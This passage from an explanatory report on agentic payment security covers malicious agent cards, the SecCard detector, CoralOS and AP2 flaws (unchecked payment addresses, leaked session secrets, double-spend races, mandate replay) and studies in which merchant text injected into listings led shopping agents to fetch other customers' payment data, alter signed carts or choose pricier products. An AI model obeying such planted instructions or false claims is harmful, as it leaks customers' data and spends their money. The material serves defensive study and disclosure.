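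| Influence the choice | Ranking manipulation | The agency claims an accuracy or popularity that nobody has measured |
| Influence the choice | Evaluator manipulation | The text asks a security checker to approve the card |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | A skill described as a price search does something else |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill chaining | Two harmless-looking skills together give the agency more access than the traveller intended |
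| Misrepresent abilities | Out-of-context skills | A hotel agent also offers to move cryptocurrency |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike characters disguise part of the text |
| Avoid detection | Context pollution | A very long description surrounds the harmful part |
| Avoid detection | URL pivot | The service address leads somewhere other than the apparent agency |
| Avoid detection | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields make the card hard to check |

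SecCard, the researchers' detector, examines a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. It first checks the card's format, then applies fixed rules that add points for warning signs such as hidden characters, unsupported claims or skills that do not match the description. It labels a card suspicious at three to seven points and malicious at eight or more. Finally, a separate language model evaluates the card's meaning. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can get a false approval but cannot make it spend money.

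The fixed rules rated the one malicious card from the census as only suspicious, while the language-model judges rated it as malicious. A judge reads at most 6 kilobytes of a card, which is enough to read more than 95% of the 310 cards in full. To be safe, an orchestrator should read no further than the judge did, or the rest of a long card would reach the orchestrator's model unchecked.

### Detection and false alarms

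The researchers compared nine models as judges. In the census test, a judge had to flag the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and leave the 282 benign ones alone. For a second test, the researchers copied 60 benign cards from the census once for each type of manipulation and planted that manipulation in the copy, which gave 600 altered cards. The first two columns of results below show numbers of cards, calculated from the published percentages.

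| Judge | Untrustworthy census cards flagged (of 28) | Benign census cards flagged (of 282) | Planted manipulations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 64.2% |
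| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 56.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% |

Phi-4 caught all 28 untrustworthy cards in the census but also flagged almost half of the benign ones, so it would reject, on average, four or five of every ten honest agencies that answered the traveller's search. GPT-5.5 would reject one in twenty. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards but missed five of the untrustworthy ones.

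A judge's success on the census was a poor guide to how well it detected the planted attacks. Mistral Nemo flagged 27 of the 28 real cards but detected only a third of the manipulations. Stricter scoring explains part of the gap, because a judge had to call a planted attack malicious if the researchers had labelled it malicious. But Mistral Nemo also detected only 40% of the attacks labelled suspicious, for which a verdict of either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted. An operator who tested it only on cards already in circulation would greatly overestimate how well it detects attacks.

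GPT-5.5's headline results are a 97.0% detection rate and a 1.7% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is based on one of the 60 unaltered cards, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 8.9%. The 5.0% rate on the 282 benign census cards is the better estimate.

On a further set of 260 artificial cards, the judges' detection rates ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 detected 86% of ranking manipulation, while Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each detected 17%. Ranking manipulation is hard to define and detect because most advertising praises the seller.

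SecCard lets the operator decide how to respond to a suspicious card. For a flight search, the orchestrator could skip suspicious cards, since there are plenty of other sellers. If the only hotel near a conference has a suspicious card, asking the traveller may be better. The judge takes between 1.1 and 16.9 seconds on average per artificial card, depending on the model, so a registry could run it once each time a provider uploads or changes a card instead of for every customer.

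The researchers did not test SecCard in front of a working orchestrator, so their detection rates don't measure how much theft it would prevent. If a judge missed 3% of malicious cards and the orchestrator's model acted on 68% of those, about 2% of malicious cards would succeed unless a payment check stopped them. But cards subtle enough to pass the judge may also be more persuasive than average, so the model might act on more than 68% of them.

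## Payment addresses, credentials and the identity of the caller

A false agent card leads to a loss only when somebody later sends a payment to the wrong account or lets the wrong party use the traveller's authority. Louck found several places in CoralOS and AP2's sample software where ordinary code allows this after the orchestrator has chosen a service, regardless of which language model the orchestrator uses.

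### The address of a hired agent

CoralOS can hire an agent that runs on another company's server and pay for its work in cryptocurrency. Suppose the traveller's orchestrator runs on CoralOS and hires a fare-search agent this way. Coral, the project behind CoralOS, documents a design in which the CoralOS server calculates the job's maximum cost and puts that sum in escrow on the Solana blockchain. The hired side claims payment from the escrow as the work proceeds. The escrow needs a recipient, so CoralOS asks the remote server for a payment address.

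If the web request succeeds, CoralOS accepts whatever text comes back as the address. It does not verify a signature on the address or compare it with information it already had about the company. The resulting escrow names that address as its beneficiary. Louck compiled version 1.4.0 from source and ran the real lookup function against a rogue server, and it returned the attacker's address without checking it.

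No funds moved on a blockchain. Louck created throwaway accounts on Solana's test network but could not complete a payment there because the service that hands out test coins limits requests. The test is good evidence that CoralOS would name the wrong beneficiary, but it does not show whether the attacker could then collect the money, since the hired side still has to submit claims.

One can reasonably object to calling this a flaw, because a company that does a job is entitled to say where it wants to be paid, as every invoice does. If the orchestrator meant to hire this server, the server can name any account and the money still goes to the party the orchestrator chose. The harm arises when the server that answers is not the party the user meant to pay. *AIP-Bench* lists the ways this could happen: an attacker interferes with DNS, changes the configuration or intercepts the connection.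 If the connection uses HTTPS, an impostor also needs a valid certificate, as with a hijacked registry.

The repair that *AIP-Bench* recommends fits this narrower problem. The remote server signs its address with a long-term key, and CoralOS checks the signature against a public key it stored beforehand. Like signed agent cards, this check stops impostors but not a company that was dishonest from the start.

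The objection is weaker against a second form of the flaw. A client that starts a session on CoralOS can write the payment address into its own request, and in Louck's test CoralOS accepted an attacker's address there too. The hired server did not choose the account in this case. Coral's sample configuration has a setting for the wallet that pays remote agents. If that wallet belongs to the operator, a client with permission to start sessions could send itself the operator's money.

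It is unclear how many installations are exposed. In version 1.1.0, Coral disabled remote agents and blockchain payments and told operators to run agents locally. Coral's *Marketplace Integration* adds that the setting for fetching marketplace entries was off by default. Louck tested the later versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, which may have enabled these features, and says the results hold for default installations. Running the lookup function does not establish this for the payment address result. An operator should first check whether the server can hire remote agents.

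The sums may also be small. The suggested price in Coral's sample listing is between $0.01 and $1.50, so an attacker might need thousands of diverted payments to make as much as they would from one stolen hotel booking. *AIP-Bench* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, but that score is a poor guide to the likely loss from each payment.

### A session secret in the logs

CoralOS gives each agent a secret, a random identifier that the agent presents when it connects to the server's tools. The secret is part of the web address of each request. Servers routinely log the addresses they receive, and Louck reports that CoralOS's default settings log them in full. Anyone who reads the log can therefore use the secret to act as the agent.

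In the live test, Louck found a secret in the logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session. The server accepted it and returned a full list of its capabilities. The secret also worked on a second interface for agents. Louck says that someone who stole the secret could follow the tool calls in the session, run language models at the operator's expense and submit payment claims. The situation was similar before version 1.1.0, when, according to OSV, somebody with a session identifier could impersonate an agent.

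However, the secret in this test leaked when the agent's own process printed its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), not through a logged web address. Louck's evidence for the leak through web addresses is the default logging level and the code that builds the addresses. That evidence is plausible, but the two leaks need different repairs.

Louck says that less detailed logging stops the leak. *AIP-Bench* recommends moving the secret into a request header and replacing every secret already in use. Even with both changes, an agent might still leak every secret by printing its environment, and searching the logs for secrets in web addresses would not reveal this.

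The debug logs of AP2's sample software contain signed credentials in the format AP2 uses for mandates. Someone who reads those logs can learn what a customer authorised, and may be able to present a copied mandate to a service that does not check who is presenting it.

### One run with three flaws

Louck combined the unsigned marketplace entries described earlier with the leaked secret and the unchecked payment address in a single run against CoralOS.

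| Link | What the attacker controls | Missing check | Whether it depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marketplace entry | The marketplace's answers | The entry comes unaltered from its publisher | Delivery does not, but acting on the text does |
| Leaked session secret | An account that can read the logs, or a server that receives the secret | No credential reaches a place where others can read it | Accounts differ |
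| False payment address | The remote server that answers | The address belongs to the party the user meant to pay | No |

The accounts differ on the attack's second step. In Louck's paper, launching the malicious agent is enough to put its secret in the logs. In *AIP-Bench*, the false entry contains an instruction to register a new tool, and the secret leaks through that registration only if the model obeys. If *AIP-Bench* is right, a model can stop the attack at this step by ignoring the instruction.

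Both sources give the combined attack a success rate of 100%, but Louck's paper describes one complete run. That run shows that the steps of the attack can work together, but it is not enough to estimate how often a model would comply. The percentages measured for false payment instructions do not provide that estimate either, because a model that refuses to change a payment address might still register a tool.

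They also differ on how the third step begins. In the paper, the attacker who controls the remote server's answer can name the payment address without having read any log. In *AIP-Bench*, the attacker uses the stolen secret to redirect the payment, so the third step depends on the second. Aviv and colleagues reserve "chain" for attacks in which each step supplies something the next one needs or removes a defence that would stop it. By that standard, Louck's run is closer to three attacks on one victim. An operator who follows the *AIP-Bench* account might conclude that protecting the secret also protects the money, but on the paper's account the attacker could still redirect the payment.

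The false entry can still make the third step easier by leading the orchestrator to hire from the attacker's server. The signature check recommended for addresses would then pass, because the orchestrator chose that server and the server can sign its own payment address. Preventing the theft would require a check on the marketplace entry or independent evidence about the company behind it.

### Callers without permission

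The last two services in the Chicago purchase, the seller's checkout and the credential provider, must determine whose requests to carry out. Neither does this properly in the Python version of AP2's sample software. The table includes a third flaw from the same software and three from CoralOS.

| Software | What goes in | Missing check | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 merchant tools | A call from anyone who can reach the server | Who the caller is | Access to the code that builds carts and completes checkouts |
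| AP2 credential provider | A valid mandate, presented by any agent | Whether this caller may receive the credential | A payment credential |
| AP2 certificate check | A mandate signed with a homemade certificate, on a system with no file of trusted certificates | Whether the certificate leads back to a trusted authority | An accepted mandate |
| CoralOS sessions | A request that another website sends through a logged-in user's browser | Whether the request came from a trusted site | A new session in that user's name |
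| CoralOS login | A return address inside a login link | Whether the address is on an approved list | A browser sent to the attacker's site with the login token |
| CoralOS event feed | An agent's request to follow another group's events | Whether the agent belongs to that group | The other group's events |

The event feed is the clearest example of authentication without authorisation. CoralOS identifies the agent making the request but never checks whether that agent may see the events. The merchant tools have no authentication, so they are a different case, although Louck puts them in the same class.

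Louck tested the merchant tools on a running server. A client with no credentials could see all five tools, which search stock, look up a product, assemble a cart, create a checkout and complete it. It then tried to complete a checkout with a made-up payment token. The server replied that it could not find the mandate, whereas a protected server would have refused the connection.

Louck concludes that a caller could bypass AP2's mandates entirely, but the test does not establish this, because the server looked for a mandate and stopped when it found none. The test does show that strangers can reach the checkout code, which leaves the mandate check as the only obstacle. A stranger who had copied a genuine mandate's identifier and payment token from a log would have a much better chance of passing that check, but Louck did not test this.

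The test also ran on a single computer. Louck excluded unencrypted connections between the sample's services from the count of 33 because their addresses all pointed to the same machine and the documentation described them as for development only. The open merchant tools could be defended on similar grounds, but a company that copied the sample onto a public server without adding a login would still be exposed.

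The sample's credential provider verifies that a mandate is valid but does not check who is presenting it, so it issues a payment credential to any agent that presents a valid mandate. In the trip example, the payment agent is supposed to receive the credential, but another agent with a copy of the mandate could request it first. AP2 treats any agent in a transaction as a potential attacker, so the sample does not defend against a threat that the protocol assumes.

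In the third AP2 case, the software contains the right check but skips it when the file of trusted certificates is missing. *AIP-Bench* reports that the default installation lacks this file. An empty list of trusted authorities should make the software trust nobody, but here it has the opposite effect. The recommended fix is to make the program refuse to start without the file.

Louck demonstrated the browser flaw in CoralOS with a script, not a browser. The script showed that the server accepts requests from any website, even when they carry the user's session cookie. This policy is wrong, but some users may be safe anyway because a browser may withhold the cookie from such requests, depending on how the server set it.

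### Two tool servers with colliding names

A caller can also do harm by answering calls meant for somebody else. Aviv and colleagues built a scenario on their testbed in which a camera shop and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. The shopping agents, the merchants' agents and the credential provider reach their tools through a shared MCP layer, and the competitor runs one of the servers on it.

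The competitor registers a price-quoting tool under the same name as the shop's tool. The shopping agent looks up tools by name across every connected server, and nothing ties the name to the server that should answer. Some quote requests therefore go to the competitor, which returns correct prices, so the customer sees nothing wrong. But each request contains the identifiers of a live transaction and cart, the amounts, and a reference to the credential provider in use.

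A real transaction identifier lets the competitor call the credential provider's tools. The provider decides whom to serve based on the channel a call comes through, and a merchant's channel looks legitimate. It answers without checking whether the caller's role allows this particular request. The platform signs every call under its own identity, and the audit log lists only the platform.

The attack needs both steps because the colliding name reveals information but gives no authority, and a call to the credential provider achieves little without a live transaction to attach it to. A company can therefore stop this attack by fixing either fault, but the one left unfixed would still be useful in some other attack.

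Aviv and colleagues propose fixes for both. The shopping agent should link each tool to one server for the whole session and reject duplicate names. Every call should carry a signature covering the caller's identity, role and transaction. The credential provider should also require a separate permission, issued for that caller and that transaction, before it runs its most sensitive tools.

Encrypted connections do not expose the collision, because the shopping agent is connected to the competitor's real server and that server does belong to a member of the platform. The fault may also be hard to find by inspecting programs one at a time. The researchers' security scanner has three layers: fixed checks on the source code, a language model that compares how the different roles describe the same transaction, and live probes. In five runs of each layer, the comparison found the colliding names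 every time and the other two layers never did. This was one planted fault on a testbed the researchers had designed, so the result is better evidence of where to look than of how reliably a scanner would find the fault elsewhere.

### Bugs in the samples and gaps in the specification

Louck examined sample code that shows developers how to implement the AP2 specification. Google publishes versions in Python and Go, and Louck compared the two to separate mistakes in the code from problems in the protocol.

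| Category | Flaws | Examples | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the Python sample | 3 | Open merchant tools; no check on who requests a credential; skipped certificate check | The Python sample and anything copied from it |
| In both samples or the code they share | 8 | Payment tokens that two requests can use; mandates in debug logs; no check for revoked tokens | Both samples and anything copied from them |
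| In the specification | 3 | An email address not tied to the calling agent; no requirement that one-time values be fresh; unenforced limits on who may be paid | AP2 itself |

The three AP2 flaws in the earlier table of callers all belong to the first category. The Go sample checks the caller against a list before it issues a credential, so AP2 permits the correct behaviour. The flaws are a reason to distrust the Python sample, but they are much weaker evidence against AP2 itself.

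Louck emphasises that the other eleven flaws persist whichever sample a company uses, and that mutual TLS does not remove them. That is true for companies that copy the samples, but a company that writes its own software from the specification might avoid all eight flaws in the middle category. The two samples also come from the same project and share some code, so a mistake in both is weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same mistake by two unrelated teams.

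The specification gaps are more serious because a careful developer could follow AP2 exactly and still have them. Their extent is less clear for payees than for email addresses. Aviv and colleagues say AP2 v0.2 requires verifiers to enforce the restrictions in a mandate signed in advance, including any list of permitted payees. But in one of their demonstrations, the mandate has no such list. The approval screen presents the unrestricted payee as flexibility for the checkout, and the user accepts this because the merchant has explained it and the software gives no warning. The stated requirement and the demonstration would both be accurate if AP2 requires a payee restriction to be enforced only when the mandate contains one.

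### Using one payment token twice

When the orchestrator completes a checkout, AP2's sample software checks a file to confirm that the payment token is unused, makes the payment and marks the token as used. There are about 70 lines of code between the check and the update, and nothing locks the file in the meantime. If two requests carry the same token, the software can read it as unused both times and make two payments on one authorisation.

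The table adds confidence intervals, based on 200 trials for each arrangement, to the results of Louck's experiment described earlier.

| Server processes | Time needed for verification | Trials with a double payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 0% | 0–2% |
| Two | 0.1 ms | 30% | 24–37% |
| Two | 2 ms | 57% | 50–64% |
| Two, with synchronised requests | | 100% | 98–100% |

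A single process of this kind works on one request until it reaches a point where it has to wait for something, and only then turns to another. Louck found no such point between the check and the mark, so the second request cannot get in between. Two processes run side by side. If *D* is the difference between the times at which they check the token and *w* is the time from check to mark, a double payment occurs when

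|*D*| < *w*.

A longer verification step increases *w*, which raises the rate from 30% to 57%. An attacker who can synchronise the requests makes *D* almost zero and succeeds every time. The middle two percentages depend on how requests happened to arrive on Louck's computer and would differ on another machine.

The zero for a single process may not hold for shops that adapt the sample. *AIP-Bench* describes the same code as calling an outside payment processor between the check and the mark, and says the process can turn to a second request while it waits. Louck's paper and the measurement contradict this. But a shop that adapts the sample will have to call a real payment processor, and its developers may well put the call between the check and the mark and let the process handle other requests while it waits. A single process would then be vulnerable too, until the processor replies.

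*AIP-Bench* suggests two repairs. The first is a lock inside the program, which would protect only a single process because each process would have its own lock. Louck found double payments only with two processes, so this lock would not prevent them. The second is a database command that marks a token as used only if it is still unused. This works for any number of processes because only one of them can mark the token as used.

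CoralOS had a similar race condition in its spending budgets, which Coral describes as a way to cap what each agent can spend. Two purchases could both pass the budget check before the server deducted the cost of either. Version 1.4.0 fixed this by putting the check and the deduction inside one lock. An operator who runs several copies of the server against one budget should make sure the lock covers all of them.

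These races occur because the merchant's own record is out of date when the second request reads it. Both requests can come from the right agent, with a genuine token and a valid signature, so even a perfect check on the origin of each would let both through. The races are therefore unrelated to transitive trust, unlike the payment-address flaw, in which CoralOS relies on a statement from a remote party without checking where it came from. A payment processor further along might still recognise the duplicate request and refuse it.

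### Disclosure and repairs

Louck reported the flaws to CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo ending on 4 October. The public version of the study left out the exact code locations and the working attacks, which Louck planned to release when the embargo ended. Operators of these platforms should assume that attackers now have these details.

Google's reward programme for flaws in open-source software declined the AP2 reports, placing them in its OT2 and OT3 tiers. Louck does not say that Google disputed the findings, so the decision is poor evidence that the flaws are harmless. Louck also independently filed three security advisories on GitHub. Responses from CoralOS and Fetch.ai were pending when the study came out on 27 July.

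By then, version 1.4.0 had fixed one of the eleven CoralOS findings, the race condition in the spending budgets. The code behind the other ten was unchanged in that version. The study does not state whether the fix was a response to Louck's report. It is unclear whether CoralOS, Fetch.ai or Google has responded or repaired anything since the embargo ended.

Fixing the three gaps in AP2's specification requires changing the protocol as well as the code. AP2's designers have said that standardisation will continue in two working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, one on agent authentication and one on payments. Until a revised specification closes the gaps, each company that adopts AP2 has to add the missing checks on email addresses, one-time values and payees itself.

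## What signed payment mandates protect and what they leave open

A company that adds all of those checks can still pay for the wrong hotel. A mandate can prove which order somebody approved and on what terms, but not that the orchestrator had good reasons to propose it.

### Two mandates for one order

Version 0.2 of AP2 splits the user's authorisation into two signed records. The checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the orchestrator may place an order, and the payment mandate proves to the payment firms that the orchestrator may pay for it. Each has a closed form, which covers one finished order, and an open form, which sets limits on an order that does not exist yet.

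| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed form | The exact order, as the merchant signed it | The payee, amount and payment method for that order |
| Open form | Permitted merchants and items | Limits on matters such as amount, payee, date and repeated use |

A shared hash ties the two mandates to the same order. When the booking agent finalises the $540 trip, it signs a file *c* that lists the items, prices and total. Both closed mandates contain the hash *H(c)*. If anyone changes the total to $545, the hash changes and neither mandate matches the new order. A thief who copies the payment mandate cannot use it for another order, as long as the payment processor compares the hashes.

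The payment firms normally see only this hash, which keeps the contents of the order private. Somebody could still hash a list of likely orders and look for a match, so AP2 requires merchants to use a signature method that adds randomness to the file. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for shops, refers to the same rule. UCP also requires merchants to return an error if they cannot find the key that verifies a mandate. AP2's Python sample, however, skips its certificate check when the list of trusted certificates is missing.

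AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out who signs what when the traveller is present:

1. The booking agent signs the finished order.
2. The orchestrator asks the credential provider which payment methods the traveller has, and picks one. No mandate exists yet.
3. The orchestrator drafts both closed mandates. The trusted surface displays them, the traveller authenticates, and the surface signs them.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential.
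5. The booking agent compares the checkout mandate with its current order, and the payment processor checks that the payment mandate carries the same hash.
6. The booking agent and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

If the traveller will be absent, the trusted surface instead signs open mandates that include the orchestrator's public key. The orchestrator later finds an order and signs the closed mandates with its private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open one, so the verifiers can check that the order stays within the limits the traveller approved. If a merchant or credential provider cannot determine whether it does, it can return an error that brings the traveller back to approve the order in person.

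AP2's documentation gives the example of an agent buying a pair of sneakers for $199. The open mandate in *Checkout Mandate* permits one pair from one shop. The matching mandate in *Payment Mandate* allows at most $200 and expires after an hour, and the agent uses it within 13 seconds. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. If the task is to buy concert tickets that go on sale next month, the mandate has to stay valid for several weeks, and anyone who takes over the orchestrator in that time can spend up to the limit.

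Earlier papers use the names from version 0.1 of AP2, which had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. The cart mandate recorded a present user's approval of a finished order, much as the closed checkout mandate does now. The intent mandate recorded an absent user's instructions, which now go into the two open mandates. The September 2026 study by Louck and colleagues tests version 0.2 but keeps the old names.

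### What a valid signature proves

If every signature and hash in the $540 purchase is valid, then somebody with the booking agent's key offered exactly this order, somebody with the approval key accepted it, and the payment is for that order. If the traveller was absent, the order also meets the conditions in the open mandates.

Under AP2, the agent's provider (the company behind the orchestrator) can hold the approval key instead of the traveller, if the verifiers trust that company. The signature then shows that the company vouches for the traveller's consent. A merchant may find this sufficient, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the traveller and the company.

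The payee field contains the merchant's identifier, name and perhaps its website, but no account number.

The signatures do not cover anything the orchestrator read before it drafted the mandates, including agent cards, hotel descriptions and its search results. Aviv and colleagues point out that checks on a finished mandate cannot repair a faulty exchange that shaped it. They add that a formal proof of the protocol has the same limitation if it models the signed records but not how the agent arrived at them.

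### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

A genuine mandate can also pay for something the user did not approve if someone reuses it or presents it elsewhere. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, published by four eBay researchers in February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2, found that AP2 did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used. Nor did it require them to check, at the moment of payment, that a mandate had reached the merchant and task it was meant for. This second check matters when many merchants share one payment processor.

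Their remedy is a verifier that every request must pass before it reaches the merchant. Besides the signature and expiry, it checks a hash of the circumstances:

*H* = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means joining the values end to end. The verifier computes this hash from the incoming request and compares it with the one in the signed mandate. It also looks up the mandate's nonce, a value meant for a single use, and records it in the same step, so two simultaneous requests with the same nonce cannot both pass.

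In simulations, a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the attacks exploited what the baseline didn't check. The tests of each part are more informative. The nonce alone stopped repeated use but not redirected mandates, and the context hash alone stopped redirected mandates but not repeated use. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took just under 4 milliseconds, including about 2.5 for the signature check, which any verifier has to do.

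The verifier rejects mandates older than 60 seconds and remembers each nonce for 60 seconds. The researchers suggest allowing for clock errors of 5 seconds either way and say this does not weaken security, but it means some mandates could be used again. If a mandate is first used one second after its creation, the verifier deletes its nonce at 61 seconds but could still accept the mandate until 65. To prevent this, the verifier has to remember nonces for longer, up to 70 seconds if it also accepts timestamps 5 seconds in the future.

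Version 0.2 of AP2 builds much of the context check into the mandates. The merchant must compare the hash in the checkout mandate with its latest version of the order. A stolen open mandate is of little use without the orchestrator's private key, and a closed mandate can be used only with the open mandate whose hash it contains. In AP2's examples, closed mandates also name their intended recipient and include a nonce.

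Protection against repeated use is weaker. Even a strict nonce check would miss a misled orchestrator signing two closed mandates under the same open one, because each would have its own new nonce. To catch this, a payment firm must track earlier payments under the open mandate. AP2 requires such tracking when a mandate permits repeated purchases under a budget, but for ordinary mandates it allows payment firms to reject overlapping orders without requiring them to.

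These improvements also depend on both sides using version 0.2. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, the orchestrator compares AP2 version identifiers loosely, so an attacker on the discovery path can direct it to a service that supports only version 0.1. Every later signature check succeeds, but the purchase lacks the newer protection against replay. Aviv and colleagues propose requiring an exact match and dropping the purchase if there is none.

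### AP2's answer to prompt injection

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it uses the constraints in an open mandate to limit the damage. If a false description leads the orchestrator to choose a bad hotel, the verifiers will still reject a price above $600.

How much a signed mandate limits losses depends on what it contains. If an open mandate permits *n* payments of at most *m* each and a total budget of *B*, a misled agent can spend at most the smaller of *nm* and *B*. The examples in AP2's documentation include twelve monthly payments, a limit of $100.50 per payment and a budget of $1,000. Together they would cap the loss at $1,000. Without the budget, the cap would be $1,206. Without either the budget or a maximum number of payments, only the expiry date would limit the total.

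AP2's specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit per payment as a whole number of cents, but the short example on the same page gives it as 100.50. Two companies that read the field differently would disagree about the limit by a factor of 100.

Ordinary software must also be able to check the constraints. AP2 defines constraints for merchants, items, amounts and dates, and companies can add their own if they specify an exact rule. Software can easily enforce "at most $600", but the orchestrator would have to judge what counts as "a quiet hotel near the station".

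When the user is present, there is no open mandate, and the user's review of the order replaces constraints. Louck and colleagues criticise AP2's sample agent for leaving its constraints empty in this mode. This is a little harsh on the sample, since the user approves the exact order, but it is a fair objection to AP2's argument about prompt injection, because the safeguard cited there does not operate in this mode. The traveller sees $540 on the screen but not the offers the orchestrator rejected or why it rejected them.

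### Three things a merchant's text can change

*Whispers of Wealth* reported the first such tests of AP2 in January 2026. The tests used a purpose-built shopping agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose one task was to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. Instructions hidden in a product description put the attacker's shoes first in 10 of 10 trials, and in none of 10 trials without them. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 51%.

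Louck and colleagues followed in September with a much larger study. They ran AP2's unmodified sample software for purchases with the user present, with made-up customers and cards. The attacker was a merchant who could write anything in its own listings. They tested three effects of that text:

- In the lookup attack, the orchestrator requests the payment methods of a different customer. The missing check is one that ties the requested account to the person who is logged in.
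- In the cart attack, the signed order differs from what the merchant displayed, for example in its items or prices. Nothing compares the two.
- In the choice attack, the orchestrator picks a more expensive product because of a false claim, such as that the cheaper one is no longer available.

| Attack | Model | Successful trials | Rate | 95% confidence interval | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
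| Lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% | The agent's log showed a request for another customer's payment methods |
| Cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 | 56% | 42–69% | The signed cart contained an item not on display, a changed price or a wrong total |
| Choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% | The agent recommended the promoted product |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default model in AP2's samples, and version 3.1 is its successor. The attacks can't be ranked by these success rates, because the choice attack ran on a different model and in different scenarios. The choice attack succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on 2.5 Flash-Lite.

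The researchers also rewrote the merchant's text over three rounds, and the success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the lookup attack and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the cart attack. The published figures are therefore a better guide to a persistent attacker's success than to a first attempt's. A successful lookup gave the agent a label for the other customer's card, of the kind that shows the brand and last four digits, rather than the full card number.

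Scoring the choice attack was harder because an agent that rejects a product may still mention it. The researchers used a program to identify which product each reply recommended, and compared its results with human-readable labels on 2,391 replies. The two disagreed on 52 replies. In 51 of those, the program had counted a successful attack as a failure, so the true success rates may be slightly higher.

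### Why a false fact is harder to refuse

The lookup and cart attacks contain commands. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a seller's text, because a product description has no legitimate reason to include them. The choice attack contains only a statement about the product. For example, a hotel might falsely report that its $90 rooms are full and offer one at $120. Honest hotels often send the same message when it is true, so an orchestrator that ignored such messages would keep trying to book unavailable rooms. To resist the attack, the orchestrator has to find out whether the claim is true.

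Louck and colleagues compared instructions with false factual claims as ways to get a model to promote a product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, which may explain some of the difference in rates. Some models are susceptible to both approaches. Two of xAI's Grok models followed the instruction in more than half of the scenarios.

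The choice attack worked on many kinds of model:

| Model | Developer | Rate of success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% | 63–81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% | 56–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% | 51–72% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% | 32–51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% | 16–33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

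The range for all 17 Google models was 23.3% to 73.3%, and the expensive Pro models did no better than the cheap ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed immune because a length limit had cut off its replies before they named a product.

Claude Opus 5 resisted by checking availability with the merchant, declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand, or suggesting a third product. Checking availability helps only if the answer comes from a source independent of whoever made the claim, because a hotel that lied in its listing can also lie when the orchestrator asks.

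The researchers conclude that a buyer cannot rely on price to get a resistant model. Their comparison of two models with the same price is weak evidence for this because both were highly vulnerable, exposing another customer's details in 95% and 85% of lookup trials. The contrast between two Google models is more persuasive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 95% of those trials and the openly available Gemma 4 31B in 5%, with 20 trials each.

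Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when researchers pasted the false claim into the chat, but the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. Fetching a page without the claim never had this effect. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. It matters because a shopping agent fetches most of its information.

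The study included no human shoppers, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. A person might well believe a shop that says a product has been discontinued, and consumer law already covers some such lies. Agents increase the scale of the deception, because one false sentence can mislead every orchestrator that reads it, and the customers may never see that sentence.

### Constraints that somebody has filled in

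Louck and colleagues also tested AP2's constraints against orders that 27 models had produced after reading false claims. They applied a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount, two limits that AP2's other sample agent, used when the user is absent, does fill in.

| What was wrong with the order | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's account | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
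| A price of $401.35 instead of the $349 on display | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price stopped all of them |
| An extra item at no change in the total | 597 | Neither limit stopped any |
| A more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

These results support AP2's position more than the paper's discussion suggests. The 597 orders with an extra item passed because the test used only two kinds of constraint. AP2 also has an item constraint, which requires the order to contain the permitted products in the right quantity and nothing else, so it should reject all of these orders.

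A more expensive product is the difficult case. A user who knows the exact price can set a tight maximum, but people usually give a shopping agent a higher limit than it may need, as the traveller did by allowing $600 for a trip that might cost $480.

### A $50 camera and an $80 mandate

Constraints protect the user only if the attacker has no say in them. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated what can happen otherwise with the purchase of a camera:

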